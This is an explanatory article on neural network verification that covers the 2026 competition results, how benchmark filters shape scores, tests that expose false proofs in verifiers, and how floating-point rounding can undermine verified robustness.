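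Each team picks one of three types of cloud machine. Ten of the thirteen tools used a machine with 32 virtual processors and a 24 GB GPU, and the other three used one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, and an incorrect one loses 150. Timeouts, crashes and "unknown" score zero, and there is no bonus for speed. The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and count a negative total as zero. The highest possible score in 2026 was therefore 2,400.

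Rescaling gives the best tool on each benchmark a score of 100, even if it leaves many queries unsolved. Every benchmark therefore has the same weight, and a correct answer counts for much more on some benchmarks than on others. SafeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, contained 1,080 queries, nearly a third of the main track, and each correct answer added 0.09 points to the overall score. On a traffic-sign benchmark with 45 queries, the best tool solved 36, so each correct answer added 2.8 points.

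### Scores and errors in 2026

The table gives the main-track results from Ladner and colleagues. The "Proved" and "Violated" columns count only answers that the organisers accepted.

| Tool | Score | Proved | Violated | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
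| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries, or 94%. It got the full 100 points on 21 of the 24 benchmarks.

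The winning tool's developers helped propose seven of the benchmarks, but its lead over Vibecheck came from the other 17, where it got every available point. On the seven, it scored 643.9 points, slightly fewer than Vibecheck's 646.1. The seven do account for about half of its 530-point lead over PyRAT.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new tool, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines published techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that the team describes as "maybe new". It finished ahead of tools that research groups had developed for years and received no penalties for its 3,108 answers. Bak had previously written nnenum, so the agent had expert direction.

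Most of Vibecheck's 65-point deficit comes from the traffic-sign set, where it found 22 violations and α,β-CROWN found 36. The set has three images for each of three networks and tests each image at five radii. A counterexample at the smallest radius is also valid at the larger ones, so it settles all five queries about an image. The 14 missing answers account for 39 points of the deficit but concern at most nine images.

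The "Incorrect" column counts both claims that a property holds when another tool has produced a valid counterexample and claims of a violation without a valid counterexample, as Agate made. The column does not show how many false proofs a tool gave. A claim that a property holds counts as correct if no counterexample contradicted it. Some of these claims are not proofs, since SobolBox infers robustness from failed searches, and NNV and n2v have modes that give only probabilistic guarantees.

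NeuralSAT missed third place because of incorrect answers. It settled 963 SafeNLP queries correctly, but 86 incorrect answers on the same benchmark wiped out all 9,630 points it had earned there. Another eight incorrect answers wiped out its points on a smaller benchmark. If it had answered "unknown" in all 94 cases, its overall score would have been about 1,866, above PyRAT's 1,814.

Six of the nine people who wrote the competition report also belong to teams with competing tools, though none works on α,β-CROWN. The organisers publish the benchmarks, raw results and scoring scripts, so others can recalculate the scores.

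### Finding violations and proving robustness

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD and then CROWN and α-CROWN. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote it partly to find benchmarks that have become too easy. It also helps to separate the two halves of a verifier's task, finding violations and proving that none exist. Overall, it found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN and completed 27% as many proofs. These totals somewhat understate its performance, because it settled no queries on eight of the 24 benchmarks.

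On the other 16 benchmarks, SuperSimple's basic attack found 1,007 violations, 93% as many as the 1,087 found by the winner, α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple produced 544 proofs, 34% as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,607. Both tools found the same 662 violations on SafeNLP, more than half of each tool's total. Without SafeNLP, SuperSimple found 81% as many violations as α,β-CROWN and still produced about a third as many proofs.

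The two tools' totals for violations differ by 80. Of those 80 violations, 45 are in SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples from PGD, and six are in a power-flow benchmark whose designers adjusted the queries until PGD failed. Another 16 are in networks that encode logical formulas, much like those in the NP-completeness proof. On ordinary classifiers, a basic attack found almost every violation that the best verifier found.

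Proofs differ much more between benchmarks. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so that benchmark can no longer be used to distinguish good verifiers from simple ones. On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, SuperSimple proved none, while α,β-CROWN proved 266. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, which may have slowed it on these large networks, but a more basic reason is that the designers of both benchmarks had already removed the images that CROWN could prove robust.

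### How filters change what a benchmark measures

A random sample of test images makes a poor benchmark if most queries are trivial. An attack settles some of these in a second and simple bounds settle others, so every tool gets the same score on them. Benchmark designers therefore filter the queries. The table shows the result for five benchmarks, with proofs first and violations second. SuperSimple uses the same kinds of methods as most of the filters, so its results show what each filter took out.

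| Benchmark | Queries | How the designers chose them | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | PGD fails and simple bounds fail | 123 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | Simple bounds fail | 127 / 33 | 0 / 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | Simple bounds fail | 139 / 38 | 0 / 35 |
| Power flow | 69 | PGD fails | 62 / 6 | 17 / 0 |
| Certified training | 60 | Drawn by solving time | 27 / 11 | 0 / 11 |

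The vision transformer benchmark contains two small transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images, and it uses a perturbation radius of 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team removed every image for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each. It also removed the images that a method like CROWN could easily prove robust, then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network.

α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of these queries, but this is a share of candidates. Verified accuracy also depends on how many images PGD broke and how many the simple bounds proved. Suppose a network classifies 6,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, PGD breaks 2,000 of those, and simple bounds prove 3,000. If a verifier then proves 61.5% of the remaining 1,000, verified accuracy is about 36%. If simple bounds had proved only 500 images, 3,500 would have remained, and the same 61.5% would give a verified accuracy of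 about 27%. In general,

verified accuracy = e + c · s,

where e is the share of all test images that the filter removed as easy to prove, c is the share left after filtering, and s is the share of those that the verifier proves. The benchmark measures only s.

A set like this favors tools with tight bounds for attention layers and efficient case splitting. A better attack doesn't help, because no tool found a counterexample to any of the 200 queries. The filter also distorts comparisons between incomplete methods. CROWN scores close to zero by construction, while an incomplete method that is weaker on the full test set can still verify some images that CROWN missed and so rank above it.

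Removing the violated queries also removes the protection against false proofs. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 queries hold, in about one second each. α,β-CROWN had not resolved 77 of them after 100 seconds. ACT's other results give little reason to think it has found a much better method for transformers, though it may have. It proved only 35 queries on CIFAR-100, while the winner proved 127. On a benchmark of distorted digits, it answered all 72 queries but was penalized on seven of the eight violated ones. The results do not show whether those seven answers were false proofs or invalid counterexamples.

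Because no counterexamples were known, the organisers had no basis for penalising any of ACT's 200 answers. The answers are best treated as unconfirmed, since the benchmark's designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. All 200 still counted in full, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score on the set to 61.5. Leaving them out would raise the other tools' scores without changing the order of the top four.

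The same team built the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets from residual networks, with 200 queries each and a limit of 100 seconds per query. It removed the images that plain CROWN could prove robust but kept some with counterexamples, about 18% in the CIFAR-100 set, to catch unsound tools. A tool that always answered "holds" would earn full marks on the transformer set, but on CIFAR-100 it would lose an average of about 19 points per query if other tools found the counterexamples. It would earn 10 points on each of the 82% of queries without counterexamples and lose 150 on each of the others.

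The mix of queries also determines how much finding violations adds to a tool's score. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple scored 20.6 by finding 33 violations and proving no queries, while NNV scored 65.6 by finding 12 violations and proving 93 queries. SuperSimple would have scored higher than NNV if the set had contained mostly vulnerable images.

The designers also used CROWN's bounds to train these networks. Networks are often easiest to verify with the kind of bound used to train them, so the benchmark may suit tools that build on CROWN, even though the filter removes images that CROWN alone can verify.

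**Power flow.** A network in this set takes the demand for power and predicts how much electricity each generator in a grid should produce. A second part calculates how far the prediction violates physical limits, such as the capacity of a power line. The property to verify is that the violation stays within a tolerance for all demands close to a given one. The designers adjusted the size of the perturbation and the tolerance until a simple version of PGD no longer found a counterexample.

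The designers didn't have to remove any images or demand profiles because they changed the properties to be verified instead. A high share of proofs therefore shows only that the properties usually hold at settings where a simple attack fails, not that the networks are robust at a radius chosen for practical reasons.

The results also provide a rare check on how often a failed attack misses a counterexample. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 queries and found six violated, so PGD had missed a counterexample in about 9% of the settled cases. SobolBox's black-box search found three violations, while SuperSimple's attack found none. This filter favours tools that search differently over those that rely on gradients. It also favours tools that can bound the sines and cosines in the second part of the network.

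The 9% figure does not apply to other benchmarks. The power-flow benchmark's designers used a simple attack and stopped adjusting the benchmark once that attack failed, so the attack probably narrowly missed some counterexamples. The transformer benchmark's designers used an attack with 1,000 restarts at a fixed radius, and nobody has found a counterexample in that benchmark.

Kaulen chose the certified training queries by how long α,β-CROWN took to settle them. For each of six networks, the set contains two queries that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that α,β-CROWN had not settled after 1,000 seconds.

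This design handicaps α,β-CROWN, since 18 of the 60 queries are ones it had already failed to settle. Some of those 18 may be easy for a tool with different strengths. The competition's time limit was also shorter, averaging six minutes per query. α,β-CROWN still came first with 38 queries, ahead of Vibecheck with 33 and NeuralSAT with 20. Its lead is more convincing than it would be if the queries had been chosen based on a rival's failures.

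Other designers make queries harder by changing the network. ReLUSplitter, from the NeuralSAT team, rewrites a network so that stable ReLUs become unstable, without changing the function it computes. The answer to every query therefore stays the same but is harder to prove. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 queries in the ReLUSplitter set, while SuperSimple and three other entrants each failed to settle at least half.

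### The certified-training networks before filtering

To make his selection, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of the six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. This experiment is much larger than the benchmark and more informative about robustness. The networks are seven-layer convolutional networks, in a standard and a wider version, trained with MTL-IBP, which combines attack loss and interval loss. All figures in the table are percentages of the test set. The last column adds the timeouts to verified accuracy, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

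| Dataset and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
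| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, or 5%. These alone used about 830 hours of computing time and left their queries undecided.

In the first pair of networks, the standard network's verified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wide network has nearly eight points more timeouts. The wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 75%, so it may be the more robust of the two but harder to verify. The ranges for the other two pairs also overlap, so more computing time or a faster verifier could reverse any of the three rankings.

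The full run also shows how much the benchmark's figures differ from the networks' robustness. The same verifier settled 95% of all queries about these six networks, whose average verified accuracy was 42%. It settled only 63% of the benchmark's queries because 30% of them are former timeouts, six times the share in the full run.

Queries in the benchmark represent different numbers of images. Three queries represent 1,433 timeouts for the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, and three represent 132 for the wide network at 8/255. One could weight the benchmark results by the sizes of all four time groups to estimate performance on the whole test set, but the published description gives only the number of timeouts.

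### Whether one verifier is best

In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) tested whether the top-ranked verifier is the right choice for every problem, using an earlier generation of tools. They collected 79 networks from the literature, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, and ran robustness queries on 100 images for each network. They compared eight complete verifiers, five on CPUs and three on GPUs, with a limit of one hour per query.

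König and colleagues left every tool on its default settings. In the competition, developers see the benchmarks in advance and adapt their tools to them, whereas most users would run a tool with its defaults. König and colleagues argue that both kinds of evaluation are useful. The organisers of the 2026 competition also list reducing tuning as an aim for future years.

The table shows how many queries the five processor-based tools settled at radius 0.012, out of 2,500 for each dataset. All the networks use ReLUs.

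| Verifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 307 |
| At least one of the five | 1,913 | 972 |
| All five | 42 | 0 |

Two of the tools rank very differently on the two datasets. nnenum came a close second on MNIST but last on CIFAR-10, where the 3 GB memory limit per query may have hurt it. Neurify came fourth on MNIST and first on CIFAR-10. Someone who chose a tool from the MNIST results alone could have made a very poor choice for CIFAR-10.

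König and colleagues measured each tool's marginal contribution, the number of queries the group of tools could no longer settle without it. They also used the Shapley value, which averages the number of queries a tool adds over every order in which the tools could join the group. Suppose tool A settles 80 queries, tool B settles 30, and together they settle 90. A's marginal contribution is 60 and B's is 10. A adds 80 queries if it joins first and 60 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 70, and B's is 20. The Shapley values add up to the 90 queries that the tools settle together.

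On MNIST, Neurify had the largest marginal contribution, although it settled fewer than half as many queries as VeriNet. König and colleagues call this contribution a sizeable fraction, but it can't have been more than about 35 queries. VeriNet settled 1,799 queries, and the other four tools together added only 114. Running several tools was therefore only modestly better than running the best one, but it was a large benefit to anyone who did not know which one that was.

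Of the 972 CIFAR-10 queries that at least one tool settled, 946 had counterexamples. Neurify's lead on CIFAR-10 therefore mostly reflects how well each tool finds counterexamples rather than how well it proves robustness. Running the same strong attack before every verifier might have removed much of that lead.

The GPU tools also differed in which queries they settled. At least one of β-CROWN, MN-BaB and BaDNB settled 2,308 of the MNIST queries, but only 948 were settled by all three. König and colleagues recommend portfolios, which run several verifiers side by side or predict the best one for each query. They add that a fair comparison must hold the total computing budget fixed, because a GPU tool uses the whole GPU for one query, while a machine with many processor cores can work on many queries at once.

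In the 2026 results, other tools could add less. α,β-CROWN left 209 main-track queries unresolved, so adding all twelve other tools could raise its total by at most 6.6%. Those 209 include the 77 vision transformer queries that only ACT reported as proved and 63 queries from the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets. These results don't show that α,β-CROWN would do as well on unfamiliar networks with its default settings, which is what König and colleagues studied.

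## Tests of the verifiers themselves

A sound method can still produce a false proof if its implementation has a bug. A correct proof can also fail to apply if the deployed network computes something slightly different from the network the verifier analysed. Researchers have found examples of both.

### False proofs that nobody notices

A false proof looks the same as a true one until someone finds a counterexample, so it can easily go unnoticed on benchmarks that exclude every query with a known counterexample.

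In the 2023 competition, no tool found a counterexample to any query in the vision transformer benchmark, and the team behind Marabou reported a proof for every one. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this 100% score was later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou relied on. ACT also got a perfect score on this benchmark in 2026, but nobody has confirmed 77 of its 200 proofs, so it is unclear whether that score is sound.

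Agreement between tools is weaker evidence that a result is correct when the tools share code. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, so an error in it can make all three agree on a wrong answer.

### Networks with a hidden counterexample

Zhou and colleagues tested verifiers on queries that they knew to be violated, using counterexamples that attacks could not find. They made each query as follows:

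1. Draw a random input with coordinates between −1 and 1, and give it a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Change every coordinate by 98 to 100% of the radius. The resulting point, near a corner of the ball, is the planned counterexample.
3. Train a network to misclassify this point but to classify the rest of the ball correctly.
4. Attack the trained network, and keep the query only if the attacks find no counterexample.

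The two aims in step 3 conflict, and ordinary adversarial training does not achieve both. Each pass through the data trains the network on new attack points, which tends to undo the corrections at old ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the attack points from the last 300 passes together. They also stopped pushing the planted point further into the wrong class once that class led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the point easier for attacks to find. In tests on four network settings, training on only the latest attack points hid no counterexamples. Using both techniques hid an average of 5.8 to 10 out of 10, depending on the setting.

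The benchmark contains 26 small networks of nine types, with 10 to 75 inputs and radii of 0.2 or 0.5. Of 260 planted counterexamples, 206 were not found by either PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, or AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. Another 260 queries have no planted counterexample, so that developers cannot assume every query is violated.

The misclassified regions are so small that random sampling has practically no chance of hitting them. In one network with 25 inputs and a perturbation radius of 0.5, the planted points were on average 0.00026 from a correctly classified input. A cube that extends 0.00026 in every direction fills about one part in 10^82 of the radius-0.5 ball, though the misclassified region may reach further in some directions.

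Zhou and colleagues then ran four verifiers, some in two versions, for up to 100 seconds per query. Any "proved" answer on a query with a planted counterexample is false.

| Verifier | Queries with a planted counterexample | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 206 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 206 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 206 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 206 | 4 |
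| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 |

The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT all concern networks with an average-pooling layer, which slides a small window across an image and replaces each window with its average. The auto_LiRPA library calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. In these networks it moves by a different distance, so the bounds were wrong, and the library gave no warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix.

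Marabou's 2023 version gave false proofs for 19 of the 20 transformer queries with a planted counterexample, and for ten queries about a network with tanh units, a smooth alternative to ReLUs. Its developers suspected that the errors came from Marabou's interaction with the quadratic programming part of Gurobi, but they had not found the exact cause.

A verifier that proves nothing makes no false proofs, so not every zero in the table is evidence of soundness. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou do not support the transformers, and on the average-pooling networks they proved none of the queries without a planted counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved no queries on the transformers, with or without a planted counterexample. Its results on networks with one convolutional layer are better evidence of soundness, because when splitting on units it proved 45% of the queries without a planted counterexample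 and none of those with one.

Zhou and colleagues also deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested the verifiers on four networks to see how serious a bug must be before the benchmark reveals it. In one experiment, they narrowed the input range and the ranges inside the network. The first false proof appeared only when they had narrowed the ranges by 26 to 50%, depending on the network and the verifier. In another, they made the verifier discard some of the new cases in each round of branch and bound, and it produced a false proof only when it discarded 38 to 45% of them.

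This insensitivity probably arises because the networks are hard to verify. The planted counterexamples lie within 2% of the edge of the ball, so narrowing the input range by 3% excludes them. But the verifier must still prove the smaller ball robust within 100 seconds, and if it times out, the bug goes undetected.

### Queries with an answer proved in advance

SoundnessBench can catch false proofs but not false reports of violations, because detecting those requires networks that are known to be robust. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriStress-GT, a set of recipes for building networks whose robustness follows from a short argument.

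One recipe uses pairs of ReLUs that cannot both be off. A miniature version has one input x between −1 and 1 and computes

a = ReLU(x + 0.1) and b = ReLU(0.1 − x).

The correct class scores the larger of a and b, and every other class scores 0. The two ReLU inputs always add up to 0.2, so at least one is 0.1 or more. The margin is therefore at least 0.1 for every x.

A verifier that bounds each ReLU separately can fail to find this argument. Both ReLU inputs range from −0.9 to 1.1, so both ReLUs are unstable, and interval bounds allow both to output 0 at once. The full version has 100 inputs and up to 128 pairs, and the correct class's score is the smallest of the pairs' results. With a limit of ten minutes per query, PyRAT proved all 14 such queries, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2.

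Another method starts with a layer that maps the whole ball to a single point. For example, ReLU(−1 − x) + ReLU(x − 1) is zero for every x between −1 and 1. The rest of the network, however large, then has a constant output on the ball.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 queries, all labelled robust. Marabou wrongly reported five as violated, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT made no such errors. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the errors to numerical tolerances, the small discrepancies a solver allows when checking whether a constraint holds. Several verifiers reported a violation when the radius was 0.999 times the critical radius. The network is robust at that radius, but so narrowly that a verifier can accept a point just outside the ball, or one with a margin just above zero, as a counterexample.

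Some of the labels are less certain than Troxell and colleagues suggest by calling them all analytically proved. For 31 queries, including those just inside the critical radius, a mixed-integer solver computed that radius, and such solvers are accurate only to within a tolerance. Another 22 queries use networks whose units raise their inputs to a power as high as 22. For these, an optimiser searched the ball from 50 random starting points for an input with a margin of zero. The query counted as robust if the search found none, which doesn't prove that none exists. The other 172 labels follow from mathematical arguments like the ones above.

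Since all 225 queries are labelled robust, a "proved" answer to any of them counts as correct, even if the verifier reached it by mistake. To look for false proofs, Troxell and colleagues also built networks with a radius larger than the critical one, and these exposed a serious bug in how an open-source verifier combines answers. They withheld the verifier's name to keep their paper anonymous during review.

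A counterexample to a robustness query can belong to any wrong class, so for a network that classifies digits, a verifier has to rule out nine classes. One verifier could start by checking these classes one at a time with a mixed-integer solver, but it appeared to return only the last result. If an input could be misclassified as a 3 but not as a 9, and 9 was checked last, the verifier would have reported the network as robust. The corrected version reports a violation as soon as it finds one, and reports a proof only after ruling out every wrong class.

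The bug does not cause a wrong result on a robust network, because the last possibility is then also impossible, like the others. A benchmark of only robust networks therefore could not have revealed it.

The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark includes queries known to have counterexamples and queries known to have none. According to Ladner and colleagues, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 logical formulas that can be satisfied by assigning true or false to their variables and 50 that cannot, with 2 to 100 variables each. Each formula is converted into a network with one hidden layer. An assignment that satisfies the formula is also a counterexample to the query, so a verifier that reports a proof for a satisfiable formula must be wrong.

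### Changing the network but not the answer

Testers can also check a verifier without knowing the right answer, by asking the same question in two forms. ReLUSplitter, the tool that makes stable ReLUs unstable without changing the network's function, lends itself to this. The following identity, for example, holds for every z:

ReLU(z) = ReLU(2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)).

If z lies between 1 and 3 throughout the ball, the ReLU on the left is always on. On the right, both inner ReLUs can be on or off, so the verifier has to approximate or split them. If it proves the original query and reports a violation for the rewritten one, at least one answer is wrong.

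Troxell and colleagues point out that a query rewritten in this way takes its label from the original benchmark. If the original query's correct answer is unknown, the rewritten query's answer is unknown too. Comparing the two versions also misses any bug that affects both in the same way.

### Comparing computed bounds with actual runs

ACT includes a check that runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the intermediate values with the bounds the verifier computed. In the two-input network at radius 1, the sum x1 + x2 ranges from −2 to 2. If a verifier claimed a range of −1.5 to 1.5, the input (0.9, 0.8) would expose the error, because its sum is 1.7. The check can find wrong bounds even when the verifier's final answer is right, and it can show at which layer the bounds first go wrong.

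Checking a verifier's bounds against random samples is much less sensitive in high dimensions, for the same reason that random sampling rarely finds counterexamples. In the earlier linear example with 784 pixels, the margin can fall by 784ε, but the worst of 350,000 random samples would typically lower it by only about 75ε. A verifier could therefore claim a range ten times too narrow and still pass. Running an attack on each unit would find more extreme values but take much longer.

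The check does not cover invalid counterexamples, which may explain ACT's own penalties in the 2026 competition.

After a test exposes a bug, developers still have to find its cause. Zhou and colleagues mention DelBugV, a 2023 tool by Elsaleh and Katz that shrinks the network that triggered the bug until only a small part responsible for the error remains.

### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

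Most verifiers prove statements about networks that compute with exact real numbers. Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore changes nothing, and

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

comes out as 0 if the computer works from left to right. In 64-bit arithmetic the result is 1, which is correct. The order of the operations also matters. If the subtraction comes first, even 32-bit arithmetic gives 1.

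In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the scores only slightly, so it matters mainly for inputs close to a decision boundary. An attacker can look for such inputs, or build a network that magnifies the differences. Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 how to exploit floating-point error to attack verified networks. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that causes numerical errors in the optimiser inside a verifier. Verifiers that rely only on bound propagation resisted that attack.

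Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the network in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if they hold for every output the network can produce in the environment where it runs, including the hardware, software, precision and order of operations. A theoretically sound verifier may not be practically sound, even if it makes no rounding errors itself.

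To demonstrate this, they started from an MNIST classifier trained to be robust at radius 0.1 and added a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that switches the network to wrong answers. A single unit with a constant input computes the sum above, and the result determines whether the backdoor is active. In one version, the network classified 98.11% of unperturbed test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, with the same weights.

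Three other backdoors respond to the order in which the computer adds a long list of numbers. Users rarely choose this order, which depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of images the network processes at once. The table shows the test accuracy of the first of these networks, which Szász and colleagues call Order1. PyTorch and Flux are software libraries for running networks.

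| Images at once | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

On the same GPU and with the same library, this network fails on almost every image when given one at a time but works normally when given ten at a time. Order2 malfunctioned in only one of the eight settings, and Order3 in none.

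Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 MNIST test images. They counted a verifier as practically sound on a network only if it proved none of the images robust. All the verifiers passed on Order1. On Order2, only the four that use DeepPoly or zonotope bounds passed, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck because those methods don't guarantee it. All the verifiers failed on Order3 and on the network that responds to precision.

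The failures on Order3 are the least worrying of these results, because nobody has seen that network misbehave. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should cover it anyway, since users can hardly list every order their system might use. Most of the verifiers failed on the precision backdoor because their results were true for exact arithmetic, but the network was then run in 32-bit arithmetic.

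Szász and colleagues tested the 32-bit version of β-CROWN on a mirror-image network that misbehaves in 64-bit arithmetic. The exact sum is 1, as in 64-bit arithmetic, so the network should misbehave in exact arithmetic too. If it does, the proofs were false even in theory, where arithmetic is exact.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a unit like the one in these backdoors, so the attacks mainly threaten people who receive a network and its proof from someone they don't trust. Careless deployment can also affect networks without backdoors, but on a smaller scale. Szász and colleagues cite work by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who produced adversarial inputs by changing only the order of operations.

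### Which counterexamples count

Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a counterexample is valid. A verifier and the program that checks its answer may compute slightly different outputs for the same input. Kaulen and colleagues found that some tools in the 2025 competition omitted the outputs or submitted ones that did not match those of the reference program. The organisers ignored the submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs.

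Earlier competitions also accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small fixed amount, so one tool could correctly prove a query while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. For example, the two-input network has a critical radius of 1.25, so it is robust at radius 1.2499. If the rules allow inputs to lie 0.0002 outside the ball, the point (1.2501, 0) is an accepted counterexample, because its margin is −0.0002. Troxell and colleagues write that the organisers settled such disagreements by majority vote.

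The 2026 rules treat inputs and outputs differently. The input must lie exactly within the ball. The organisers then run the network in a fixed version of the software, on the processor of the type of machine that the tool's developers chose, and sort the counterexample into one of three groups:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. It earns full points, and any tool that claimed a proof receives the penalty.
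- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the counterexample is "correct with tolerance". It also earns full points, but it does not count against tools that claimed a proof.
- Otherwise the answer is incorrect.

At radius 1.24996, the smallest margin of the two-input network is 0.00008, so the network is robust. Under the rule, a tool that proves robustness and a tool that submits the point (1.24996, 0) as a counterexample still both earn full points, even though their answers contradict each other. However, a borderline counterexample can no longer cause a correct proof to be scored as an error.

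Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not remove the underlying problem. The reference program also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may pass or fail depending on how the program does the computation. Using the same software each time makes the competition's decision repeatable, but another machine may still give a different result.

A pre-filter is safe only if every query it removes has a real counterexample. If an attack counts any margin below 0.0001 as a counterexample, or runs in 32-bit arithmetic on a GPU, it may remove an input that a sound verifier could have proved robust in exact arithmetic. The reported robust accuracy can then be too low.

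A cautious pre-filter would remove an input only if its counterexample lies within the ball in exact arithmetic and the wrong class leads by clearly more than the rounding error. It would send borderline inputs to the verifier. But if someone cares about the network as it runs on a particular machine, an input that this machine misclassifies is a real failure, even if the network is robust in exact arithmetic. A report should therefore say whether its robust accuracy is for exact arithmetic or for a particular machine.

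On an ordinary test set, few inputs are this close to the boundary. For the network mnist-net from the earlier comparison, robust accuracy fell by 54 percentage points between radii 0.012 and 0.04. If the decline is roughly even across that range, about 6 in 10,000 inputs have a critical radius in a band around 0.03 that is 0.1% of that radius wide. The problem is larger in benchmarks that deliberately place queries near the critical radius and in searches for the critical radius itself.

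### Remedies and what they cost

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by outward rounding, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The final range then contains the exact value, but the bounds are slightly wider and need some extra computation. PyRAT's developers say the tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic, but since 2026 they have limited this claim to CPUs.

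Outward rounding does not guarantee practical soundness, because the running network may add numbers in a different order from the verifier. For example, a verifier that computes 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic gets a range containing only 2, since every step is exact. If the network starts with 16,777,216, adds each 1 separately and then subtracts 16,777,216, both ones are lost to rounding and it outputs 0. A verifier that used the network's order with outward rounding would get a range from 0 to 4, which contains both results.

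Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover every possible order of addition if the verifier uses the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always work, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding those orders is NP-hard in general, as a closely related problem is known to be.

Rounding error becomes manageable if the network always runs with the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations. Bound propagation that follows the same steps and rounds outwards is then practically sound. The proof holds only for that setup, so a new processor or a different batch size may require a new proof. Fixing the order may also slow the network on parallel hardware, which often adds numbers in whatever order the partial results arrive. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative. It stores numbers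 with a fixed number of digits after the point, so the rounding error can be bounded in advance.

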